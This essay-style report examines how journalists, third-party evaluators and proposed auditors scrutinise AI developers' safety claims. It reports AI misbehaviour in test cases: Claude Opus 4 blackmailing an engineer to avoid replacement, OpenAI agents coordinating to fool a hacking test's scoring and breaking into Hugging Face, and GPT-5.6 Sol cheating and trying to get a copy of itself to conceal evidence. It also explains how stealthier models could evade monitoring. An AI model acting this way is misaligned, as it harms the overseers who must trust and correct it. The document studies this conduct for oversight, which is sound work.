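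Reporters rely on specialists, and those who can comment quickly often work for advocacy groups. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, asked whether the models had reached "critical", the highest risk level in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Nolan quoted people from Encode, the Midas Project and the AI Policy Network, who all suspected that the models had reached it. OpenAI did not answer the question.

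Tyler Johnson, who founded the Midas Project, also gave the best reason to doubt his own argument. The framework refers to previously unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and he said it was unclear whether the flaws used in the attack were serious enough. A reporter without a background in computer security could easily have missed this. The reporter was fortunate that Johnson raised it, since an advocate has little reason to point out weaknesses in his own case. The other people who could have helped her either work for developers or have signed non-disclosure agreements with them.

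### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and said it beat rival models on common benchmarks by "meaningful margins", but published no model card. Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI policy, was one of the first to notice and reported the omission within days. Its writer found that Google's announcement did not mention safety. He compared the omission with a promise Google made at the White House in July 2023 to publish a report for every significant new model more powerful than the existing frontier. The promise covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, going by Google's own claims about its performance.

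The check needed only two public documents and someone who remembered the older one. In the same issue of *Transformer*, its author announced a few weeks off, so the newsletter did not come out again until late April.

Google responded to other reporters, with a spokesperson telling *Fortune* on April 2 that it had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". The next day, Google's head of product for Gemini told *TechCrunch* that the model card was missing because the release was "experimental". *TIME* later pointed out that Google had by then offered the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

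On April 9, in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) compared the release with promises in the White House commitments, a G7 code of conduct, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They also asked Google whether the British or American government's testing institutes had examined the model. Google did not answer, although it had promised in Seoul to explain how governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing risks.

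Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on April 16, 22 days after releasing the model, with a brief section on safety tests. The criticism of the card in Kahn and Nolan (2025), *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, came from posts on X by one specialist, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank. He called the card "meager" and suggested that Google either had not finished its safety testing or had a new policy of holding back results until a model's full release. Neither he nor the reporters could tell which was true. Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had broken its commitments.

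On April 28 Google expanded the card to 17 pages, with results for specific evaluations. Google concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. It mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

A smaller change attracted less attention. In the first version of the card, Google promised regular additional reports on dangerous-capability evaluations, with one "coming soon". The introduction to the May 9 version omitted this promise and said that model cards might change from time to time. The expanded card may have made one of those reports unnecessary, but that doesn't explain why Google dropped the promise of regular ones. Anyone who had saved the April version could have found the change in a minute, yet the August articles in *Fortune* and *TIME* do not mention it.

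### The letter from British legislators

On August 29, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of a "troubling breach of trust" in the *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). The signatories included the former defence secretary Des Browne, and their number later rose to 63. PauseAI UK, a campaign group, organised the letter and asked its volunteers to email their members of parliament. PauseAI's background document for the letter, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, relied partly on earlier journalism, citing the April articles in *Fortune* and TechCrunch as evidence of what Google had and hadn't said.

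The letter asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for publishing safety reports, and to state which outsiders had tested each model and when. Google told *TIME* and *Fortune* that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent safety checks by the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body. It also told *TIME* that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after March 25. Someone who read only the *Fortune* article, Nolan (2025), *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, could reasonably have concluded that the institute had tested the model before its release. Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as testers.

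This was the most valuable fact to come out of the affair, and it took five months to emerge. It partly met the letter's third request, but only for this model. Google's statements to the two magazines did not include a new definition of deployment or a timetable.

Whether Google broke its word depends on the promise. The promises to report publicly on a model's capabilities and risks set no deadline, so Google could argue that it kept them even though it published the model card late. That defence is weak, because people need safety information when they start using a model, but it is consistent with the text. Google's conduct is harder to defend under the promise to explain the role of outside testers, since it refused for months to say whether a government had tested the model. PauseAI similarly accuses Google of violating the spirit of the promise to assess risks before deployment and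 the letter of the promise about outside testers.

The press coverage also contained mistakes. Both August articles date the Seoul summit to February 2024, although *Fortune* had correctly given May in its April article. The error is trivial, but it shows that even a simple fact may get little checking on the day of publication.

The legislators' letter concentrated on when the safety report came out and who had tested the model. It did not ask whether the tests supported Google's conclusion that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Stein-Perlman examined the evidence for that conclusion. Google mentioned open-ended attempts to get dangerous help from the model, but it reported results only from six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison. It also did not say what result would have led it to a different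 conclusion.

### The Claude Opus 4 blackmail test

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4 on the day of the model's release in May 2025, and got far more alarming headlines than Google did. In one test, the model played an assistant at a fictional company and read emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer cancelled the replacement. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system shared its values and was more capable.

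According to the card, Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When the model had other ways to argue for its survival, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as sending pleas to decision-makers.

TechCrunch's headline said that the model turned to blackmail "when engineers try to take it offline". The BBC's said that an AI system resorted to blackmail "if told it will be removed". Both articles explained further down that the model's choices had been restricted, so a careful reader would not have been misled. But someone who read only the headlines could have believed that the model had threatened real engineers, or that it would do so whenever someone tried to switch it off. The 84% figure measures how often the model chose blackmail in one artificial situation, not how often such situations come up in ordinary use.

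The test still deserved coverage because it showed that a model trained to be helpful may not accept its replacement, when many people would have guessed that it would. The reporters described the card's claim accurately but could not have checked it, because the card gave so few details. A commenter on the forum LessWrong expected a thorough article or paper behind the publicity and found only several lines in the card.

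In June, Anthropic published a longer study, *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios. Models from Google and OpenAI also resorted to blackmail in many runs, so the behaviour was not unique to Claude. Anthropic released its code, which let outsiders run the scenarios. The publicity may have encouraged Anthropic to explain more, but it had probably begun a study this large before the headlines appeared.

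Stein-Perlman pointed out in reply to the commenter that Anthropic based its case for releasing the model on its dangerous-capability evaluations, which included virology tests and hacking exercises, and not on alignment tests like this one. The most widely reported result in the card therefore had little to do with the release decision. A journalist who wanted to question that decision would have had to write about the dangerous-capability evaluations instead.

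This gives developers a poor incentive. Anthropic ran an unusual test, disclosed an embarrassing result and got headlines about blackmail. Google published nothing about safety when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the early criticism came mostly from specialists and the business and technology press. A communications department comparing the two cases could easily decide to leave the anecdotes out.

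### Writers who read the whole card

A few independent writers read the virology and hacking sections of system cards. Zvi Mowshowitz often publishes a review within days of a major release. He goes through the card roughly in order, quoting it at length and commenting on each part, and splits his reviews of the largest releases into several posts. His review of Claude Opus 5, for example, criticised that model's saturated autonomy tests.

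His posts are free to read, and some readers choose to pay for a subscription. This partly solves the public good problem, because many readers share the cost of each review. His newsletter also has room for findings that would not make a headline, such as a developer doing something well. But his readers are mainly people who already follow AI closely. Posts on LessWrong are also free, and their writers earn votes from other users and a reputation in the field. Researchers at developers and evaluators read the forum, so a good post can reach the people who could fix the problem.

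Stein-Perlman published his review of reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic within three weeks of the release of Claude Opus 4. For each company, he asked what it concluded, what results it gave, and whether it explained how the results supported the conclusion. OpenAI reported four biology tests of its o3 model, which did well on the first and matched or beat human experts on the others. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was only close to being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and did not explain what result would have shown that it could. Stein-Perlman claimed that the published tests did not rule out that o3 was dangerous, but he did not claim that it was.

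He also compared the cards with older documents. In the card for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that models scored too high on LAB-Bench, a biology test, for it to rule out danger any longer. In the next card, Anthropic reported that its models were below the threshold on the same test and left out the earlier warning, so someone who read only that card would have had no reason to object.

Another comparison used a score from METR, an outside tester. Anthropic had scored Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 on a set of AI research tasks and the newer Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24, but METR had already scored Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51 on the same tasks. The difference between METR's and Anthropic's scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, and Stein-Perlman assumed this was because Anthropic had done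 less to bring out the model's abilities. His guess is plausible, but he could not confirm it without the test records.

He acknowledged that he had "cherry-picked" examples of bad elicitation because public information made systematic analysis impossible. The examples show that published scores can be far too low, but not how often this happens, so they can't establish his conclusion that companies' reported scores substantially understate their models' abilities overall. One commenter defended the companies' high thresholds, arguing that current tests exaggerate how useful a model is for real work because they don't require long-term memory or continuous learning.

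Stein-Perlman doubted that his work would change much. He did not expect test results to have much influence on companies' safeguards or releases, and did not really see how they would help governments either. He wrote the review because nobody had set out the problems, though some experts already knew about them.

### What pollution figures reveal about news coverage

Nobody seems to have measured which claims in system cards become news, or what the coverage costs a developer. Economists have studied both questions for industrial pollution. After a chemical disaster in Bhopal, India, Congress required American factories to report their annual releases of more than 320 chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency first published the data, called the Toxics Release Inventory, in June 1989.

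Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that the more pollution a company reported, the more likely print journalists were to write about it. He also estimated how each company's shares usually moved with the market and compared this prediction with how they moved when the pollution figures came out. If a share that normally matches the market gains 0.7% on a day when the market gains 1%, its "abnormal return" is -0.3%.

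*On the Obligation to Provide Environmental Information in the 21st Century* (Massier and Römer, 2012) reports that 436 listed companies had an average abnormal return of -0.284% on the day the figures were published, an average loss of $4.1 million in market value per company. From that day through the fifth day after it, the abnormal return was -1.2%. The companies already knew the figures, but investors evidently learned something from them.

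Laguna (2009) notes in *Unexpected Media Coverage and Stock Market Outcomes* that press coverage of a company's pollution made no difference to the size of its loss in Hamilton's study. Investors apparently reacted to the data without needing journalists to point it out. Yet when Japan published a similar register in 2003, share prices did not fall significantly, even for the 50 largest polluters. The researchers who studied it attributed this to a lack of media attention and of pressure from campaign groups. Both findings could be right if investors care about the general risk of public pressure, whether or not the press has covered a particular company.

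Newspapers may influence the polluters more directly. Campa (2012), in *Press and Leaks*, a working paper, compared American factories with many newspapers nearby to factories with few. In her model, a factory pays for a cleaner process when the expected loss from bad publicity is greater than the extra cost. Suppose a critical article would cost a factory $1 million in sales. Campa's estimates imply an average chance of coverage of about 2.5%, so the expected loss is $25,000. Having three newspapers five miles away instead of one raises the chance by 0.4 percentage points, which raises the expected loss to $29,000. A cleaner process that costs an extra $27,000 would then be worth buying, even if no article ever appeared.

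Campa found that a factory with a very high density of local newspapers released about 15% less pollution than a similar one with a very low density. The effect was greatest in industries that sell mainly to consumers. However, places with many newspapers may differ in other ways that discourage pollution. Campa compared factories in the same county and industry to reduce this problem, and argued that the remaining differences were unlikely to explain the result. She also estimated that total emissions would be only 3% higher if no factory had a newspaper nearby.

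Two ideas from this research seem likely to apply to AI. Reporters are drawn to large, alarming numbers, and a company may behave better because it expects reporters to scrutinize it. The financial result is less likely to apply. Google's share price depends on many things besides Gemini, and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when it released Claude Opus 4.

The data also differ. Factories had to report the same list of chemicals, by weight, and the agency published their figures together, whereas AI developers mostly choose their own tests, decide what counts as a dangerous score, and publish when they release a model. In 2003, within two days of the release of new pollution data, local newspapers in California ran five articles that featured a Chevron refinery as one of the Bay Area's top polluters. Its emissions fell by half over the next six years, compared with 7% at a similar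 Chevron refinery in Mississippi whose emissions got no press coverage between 2003 and 2008. Reporters could write those articles because the figures for every factory were in the same unit, but they can't rank AI developers in the same way from system cards.

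## Evaluators with access to the models

Journalists and watchdog groups can compare the documents a developer publishes, but they can't see the test logs behind them, as third-party evaluators sometimes can. A developer may also let evaluators test a model before its release, read its written reasoning or question the staff who trained it. This access makes a check easier and more likely to find a real error. It also gives evaluators something to lose, because the developer can refuse access next time.

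### What access adds

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows why a score alone can mislead. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

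Someone who saw only which tasks the model had passed would have arrived at the highest of the three figures. METR considered none of them robust. It still judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, but despite its unusual access, it based that judgment partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

Access also lets outsiders test safeguards that customers never see. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. In October one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, did the same at OpenAI for three weeks. METR reports that both exercises found new vulnerabilities. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex concerned this kind of monitoring, but the group had to judge the monitoring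 from a few sentences in a system card.

Governments have their own testers, mainly the UK AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that these two bodies found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Finding such problems before release may be the most useful thing an evaluator can do, though the public often learns little about it.

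### The terms of an engagement

The developer usually chooses who tests its model. OpenAI, which could have picked other evaluators or none, told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with the British and American government institutes and three private organisations. The private organisations were METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers; and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular.

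Government institutes don't need a developer's money, but they need its cooperation. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The British institute had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June and shared the results with its American counterpart. Access also depends on politics. The Trump administration at one point blocked the transfer of American models to the British institute. It lifted the block about a month after the White House accord of September 2026, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*.

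Evaluators may receive checkpoints, which are copies of a model that developers save during training. An early checkpoint gives evaluators more time, but the released model may behave differently. OpenAI gave the testers of its o3 model both early checkpoints and the final release candidates.

Access to a company's internal documents can matter as much as access to its model. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, reading the full text and assessing whether Anthropic's stated reasons for its redactions were good. An ordinary reader can see that a passage is missing but can't judge whether removing it was justified.

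Evaluators often have little time with a model; METR, for example, had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5. A rushed evaluator may miss abilities that an attacker with months would find, so a reassuring result from a short test is weaker evidence than an alarming one.

An evaluator can benefit from a developer's goodwill even if it refuses the developer's money. METR takes no fee and said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But developers give it free access and credits, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

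The last term concerns publication. OpenAI reviewed METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol under an informal understanding that it would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone in response. However, METR acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

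Developers have secrets to protect. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest level it limits access even within its own staff. In two security incidents in 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's infrastructure. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but a developer could reasonably ask for better protection before sharing an unreleased model.

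### Six days inside OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a Redwood researcher working for METR went to OpenAI's offices to study what the agents had done. They describe the work in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI ran its agents on ExploitGym, a hacking test in which an agent must use a particular security flaw to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents looking for a way to cheat found they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined an attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, so that they could fool it, more than to steal the answers.

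The investigators had planned to stay for two days. On that visit they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This search was likely to miss agents that used the message board but didn't take part in the attack. The investigators pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the third visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simpler search for any contact with the main message board. METR revised its report substantially after each return visit, so a report based on the first two days could have been misleading.

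METR also checked whether the larger set was complete. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this it estimated that the set covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An evaluator who depends on records selected by the developer can use this method to estimate how much is missing.

METR and OpenAI agreed on a narrow scope that excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had compromised its systems and how good OpenAI's own investigation was. METR also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had withdrawn even from its own researchers. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation requires running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. In August, METR had most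 of the transcripts and spoke to nine researchers in some depth, but it could not explain how training had produced the behaviour.

Another limitation was that the investigators had to rely on AI to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the attack. One of these AI assistants summarised an agent's attempt to plant malicious code without making clear that it was malicious. METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

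OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private version had more than a hundred. METR says it knew of no important redactions beyond those it marked. METR also edited the report's emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. It admits to worrying that a harsh report would discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and says this worry affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction.

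METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no sign that it altered the figures. But readers can't tell whether it would have emphasized different things if it did not need OpenAI's cooperation again. The financial auditors who lost clients after exposing fraud faced a more direct version of this problem. METR had no fee at stake, but it still had a reason to soften its wording.

### Four levels of assurance

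Brundage and colleagues want to replace such one-off arrangements with regular audits of the leading developers. They argue that publication can't be enough because many important details are confidential for good reasons and take an expert to interpret. A public score rarely comes with the exact conditions of the test, and readers can't tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

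They expect the problem to grow. Developers may use their most dangerous models only internally, where customers can't test them, and may publish less about their safeguards to avoid helping attackers. More capable models may also deceive their testers or deliberately do badly on tests.

They think audits should cover the whole company because an auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the overall danger. An auditor might confirm that a chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks, but the developer may also have an internal version without the same restrictions, or may give the chatbot a new tool a week later. The refusals matter even less if thieves can copy the model's weights, because the thieves can then run the model without its safeguards.

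The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An auditor at a higher level takes less on trust.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can use | What the audit can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Finds some honest mistakes, mainly about one system |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer | Some access to model internals, records of computing use and past incidents, staff from across the company | Repeats some of the developer's tests and assesses wider company practices |
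| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to model internals and authority to examine any area of concern | Finds subtler errors and starts to address deliberate deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full view of systems, hardware and management | Rules out significant deception by the company |

If a developer fails to mention a large internal model, an AAL-1 auditor might never hear of it, because that auditor relies on the company's written statements about its training. An AAL-2 auditor has records of how the company used its computers, and could ask what a large unexplained block of computing was for.

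Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all developers near the frontier and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. They think nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits, so as of December 2025 the best existing practice reached only the lowest level of their scale.

Most evaluators at that time had the same access as ordinary customers. Their contracts were usually confidential, and they tested models much more often than they examined how a company made decisions. They also tended to test a model once and not again after the developer changed it. By the proposal's standard, METR's investigation at OpenAI would count as limited. METR had unusually detailed evidence about one incident, but the investigation lasted six days and did not examine the company's safeguards.

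The proposal has more than forty contributors, some from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, another evaluator. These organisations would probably get more work and influence if developers adopted it, but their experience is also a reason to take their account of current practice seriously. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits will always cost money, could become a formality and could put careful developers at a disadvantage if their rivals refuse to take part. They want private organisations to do most of the auditing, with governments setting standards and punishing negligent auditors.

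### Who should choose and pay the auditor

Brundage and colleagues are wary of "auditee pays" arrangements, and cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They want auditors to disclose financial ties, observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry, and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient reviewer. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

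The best evidence on changing these incentives comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The state required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. Under this system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine particles in the air), but independent measurements put the true share at about 59%.

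The researchers worked with the state regulator and randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system. Under this system, the researchers assigned auditors at random, instead of letting plants choose them, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers revisited a random sample of plants to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

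Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the plants that polluted most. This is stronger evidence than the history of auditing after Enron, because the two groups differed only by chance before the experiment began. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show whether random assignment, central payment or the repeated measurements mattered most.

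AI developers and evaluators have adopted very little of this. Developers chose the private evaluators in every case described here. METR's independent funding removes the pressure of relying on a developer's fee, but the money comes from donors, who can stop giving, and not from a common pool. No AI evaluator seems to face routine checks on its own work. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American financial auditors, which could carry out such checks.

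Some of the Gujarat design would be hard to transfer. An engineer can repeat a chimney measurement in an afternoon, but two good evaluators may disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. There are also few qualified evaluators, and a developer might have to admit one it didn't trust with its secrets. Still, choosing at random among even three qualified organisations would stop a developer from always picking the most lenient. A second team could also repeat a randomly chosen part of each evaluation.

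### What developers want from evaluators

Developers say they welcome outside testing. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, which it describes as open-ended work by outside teams using their own methods. For GPT-5, these tests covered subjects such as deception, hacking and planning laboratory work. OpenAI uses the results to supplement its own evaluations, which remain the basis for decisions under its safety framework.

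OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) concentrates on how to design valid tests for newer models, since older evaluations often treated a model as a chatbot that answers questions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading developers, has also published initial best practices. Better methods would help, because even an independent evaluator can mislead the public if it gets the test wrong. But the Gujarat auditors knew how to take measurements and still reported false ones because of who hired them.

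The sharpest disagreement is about secrecy. Developers fear that evaluators working inside the company could carry its methods to rivals. They have discussed having employees watch the evaluators and preventing an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what*. Having employees watch could discourage staff from speaking openly. Preventing evaluators from working at two developers at once seems fair, although it would worsen a shortage of evaluators. The information a company most wants to protect, such as how it trained a model, may also be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

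### The promise of embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised the same kind of access at OpenAI. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter listing minimum conditions, including control over findings and protection from retaliation.

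The terms under negotiation were less generous at first. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew would control their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but did not seek approval over whole reports.

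Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. The evaluators' letter argued against using reviewers with other significant business ties to the developer. Faculty may do good work, but publishing something damaging would put a valuable partnership at risk.

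METR got better terms on October 15. Reuters reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR employees received offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly question these without revealing what they cover.

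Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The third tier, which includes METR, adds access like an employee's. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, is in the lowest tier and so needs approval to publish its findings. Anthropic has said it may expand SecureBio's rights later.

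OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. The company linked them to its commitments under the White House accord in a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but pointed out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise. The table shows the main arrangements at both companies, except Faculty's. There, "reinforcement learning" means training a model by rewarding successful behaviour.

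| Evaluator and developer | Work | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, privileged legal information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of the risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company; six people for four months | Restrictions on contact with staff and on publishing what they say |
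| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers only that run in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of the company's alignment tests; six weeks | Can't publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms are an example of a compromise. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, which is a useful safeguard, though a reader would still have to guess what the employee said.

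Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none can read its internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

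Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also thought the terms would make it easy to hide problems. They had worked closely on the METR investigation, and OpenAI said it dismissed them over how they shared information with outside collaborators, according to thezvi. Whether or not OpenAI was right to dismiss them, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

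The OpenAI evaluators' planned work shows the gap between promise and practice most clearly. thezvi points out that none of the four will mainly check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. California's SB 53 makes those commitments legally binding, so an evaluator with access to the records could settle disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes much closer to the original pledge, but it too exists only because Anthropic agreed to it.

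### Whether anyone can test for alignment

Several of these evaluators will look for signs of misalignment. Redwood Research has argued that alignment assessments are less reliable than both developers and evaluators suggest. METR's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol are one reason to doubt these assessments.

OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model cheating and hiding misbehaviour, including trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found the detection reassuring, because a company that detects such behaviour would probably detect worse tendencies too. But METR said it might worry more about a future model that was caught misbehaving less often, because it could have learned to avoid detection.

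Suppose a model misbehaves 100 times, clumsily in 80 cases and skilfully in 20. Monitoring catches 90% of the clumsy cases and 10% of the skilful ones, so the company records 74 incidents. Training then makes the model stealthier, and it misbehaves clumsily 40 times and skilfully 60 times. The same monitoring now catches 42 incidents, a fall of 43%, although the model misbehaves as often as before.

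An evaluator who sees only the incident records can't distinguish this from real improvement. METR thinks that a test before release can't settle the question either, and that evaluators need deep access to the company's internal systems. For example, it helps evaluators to know whether the developer has penalised a model for expressing bad intentions in its written reasoning, because the penalty might teach the model to stop writing them down. METR gave OpenAI credit for avoiding this kind of training.

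Apollo's assessment at OpenAI addresses the problem more directly. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting the company, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitoring could detect the reasoning behind it. The claim about internal use is weak without the claim about detection, because monitoring that misses attempts would also produce a clean record. Even if Apollo confirms all four claims, they may not hold for the next model.

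### Researchers without a contract

Most researchers never get an agreement with a developer. They can test a model as ordinary customers, but a test for dangerous behaviour often looks like misuse, and the company's terms may forbid it. In March 2024 more than 200 researchers signed an open letter warning that developers applied such rules too broadly. ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* reports that the signatories feared losing their accounts or facing legal action.

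The fear of a ban adds to the cost of every check. If a ban would cost a researcher $30,000 in lost work and she thinks a test has a 10% chance of leading to one, she can expect the test to cost her an extra $3,000 on average. A careful researcher may then choose a safer subject, even if nobody has ever been banned for running the test she had in mind.

The signatories asked for a "safe harbor", a promise that companies will not punish researchers who test their models responsibly. Developers could object that an attacker would claim to be a researcher. Brundage and colleagues try to answer this by limiting the protection to people who act in good faith and follow established practices. They want policymakers as well as companies to provide it. Someone would still have to decide who qualifies, and the developer has an interest in that decision.

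A safe harbour also wouldn't give researchers the model versions they need. Even METR's investigators ran into OpenAI's cybersecurity filters while analysing the Hugging Face attack, and could do much of their work only because the company switched the filters off. An outsider would have had to stop there or use a model with public weights.

The letter also called for direct channels for researchers to report flaws. Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance said that without them, researchers could have an impact only by publicly exposing a company's failures. A private channel gives the developer time to fix a dangerous flaw before attackers learn about it, but the developer could also use the channel to keep the flaw secret. Letting the researcher publish after a deadline would reduce that risk. Computer security companies often also pay outsiders for valid reports,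 which gives researchers without a contract a reason to look for flaws.

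## Customers, investors and insurers

Companies that use a model, own shares in its developer, or insure the developer or its customers can lose money if the model has a flaw. They can often afford an expert review that a campaigner or researcher can't. But a company will normally pay to find only the flaws that would cost it money.

### Losses that fall on someone else

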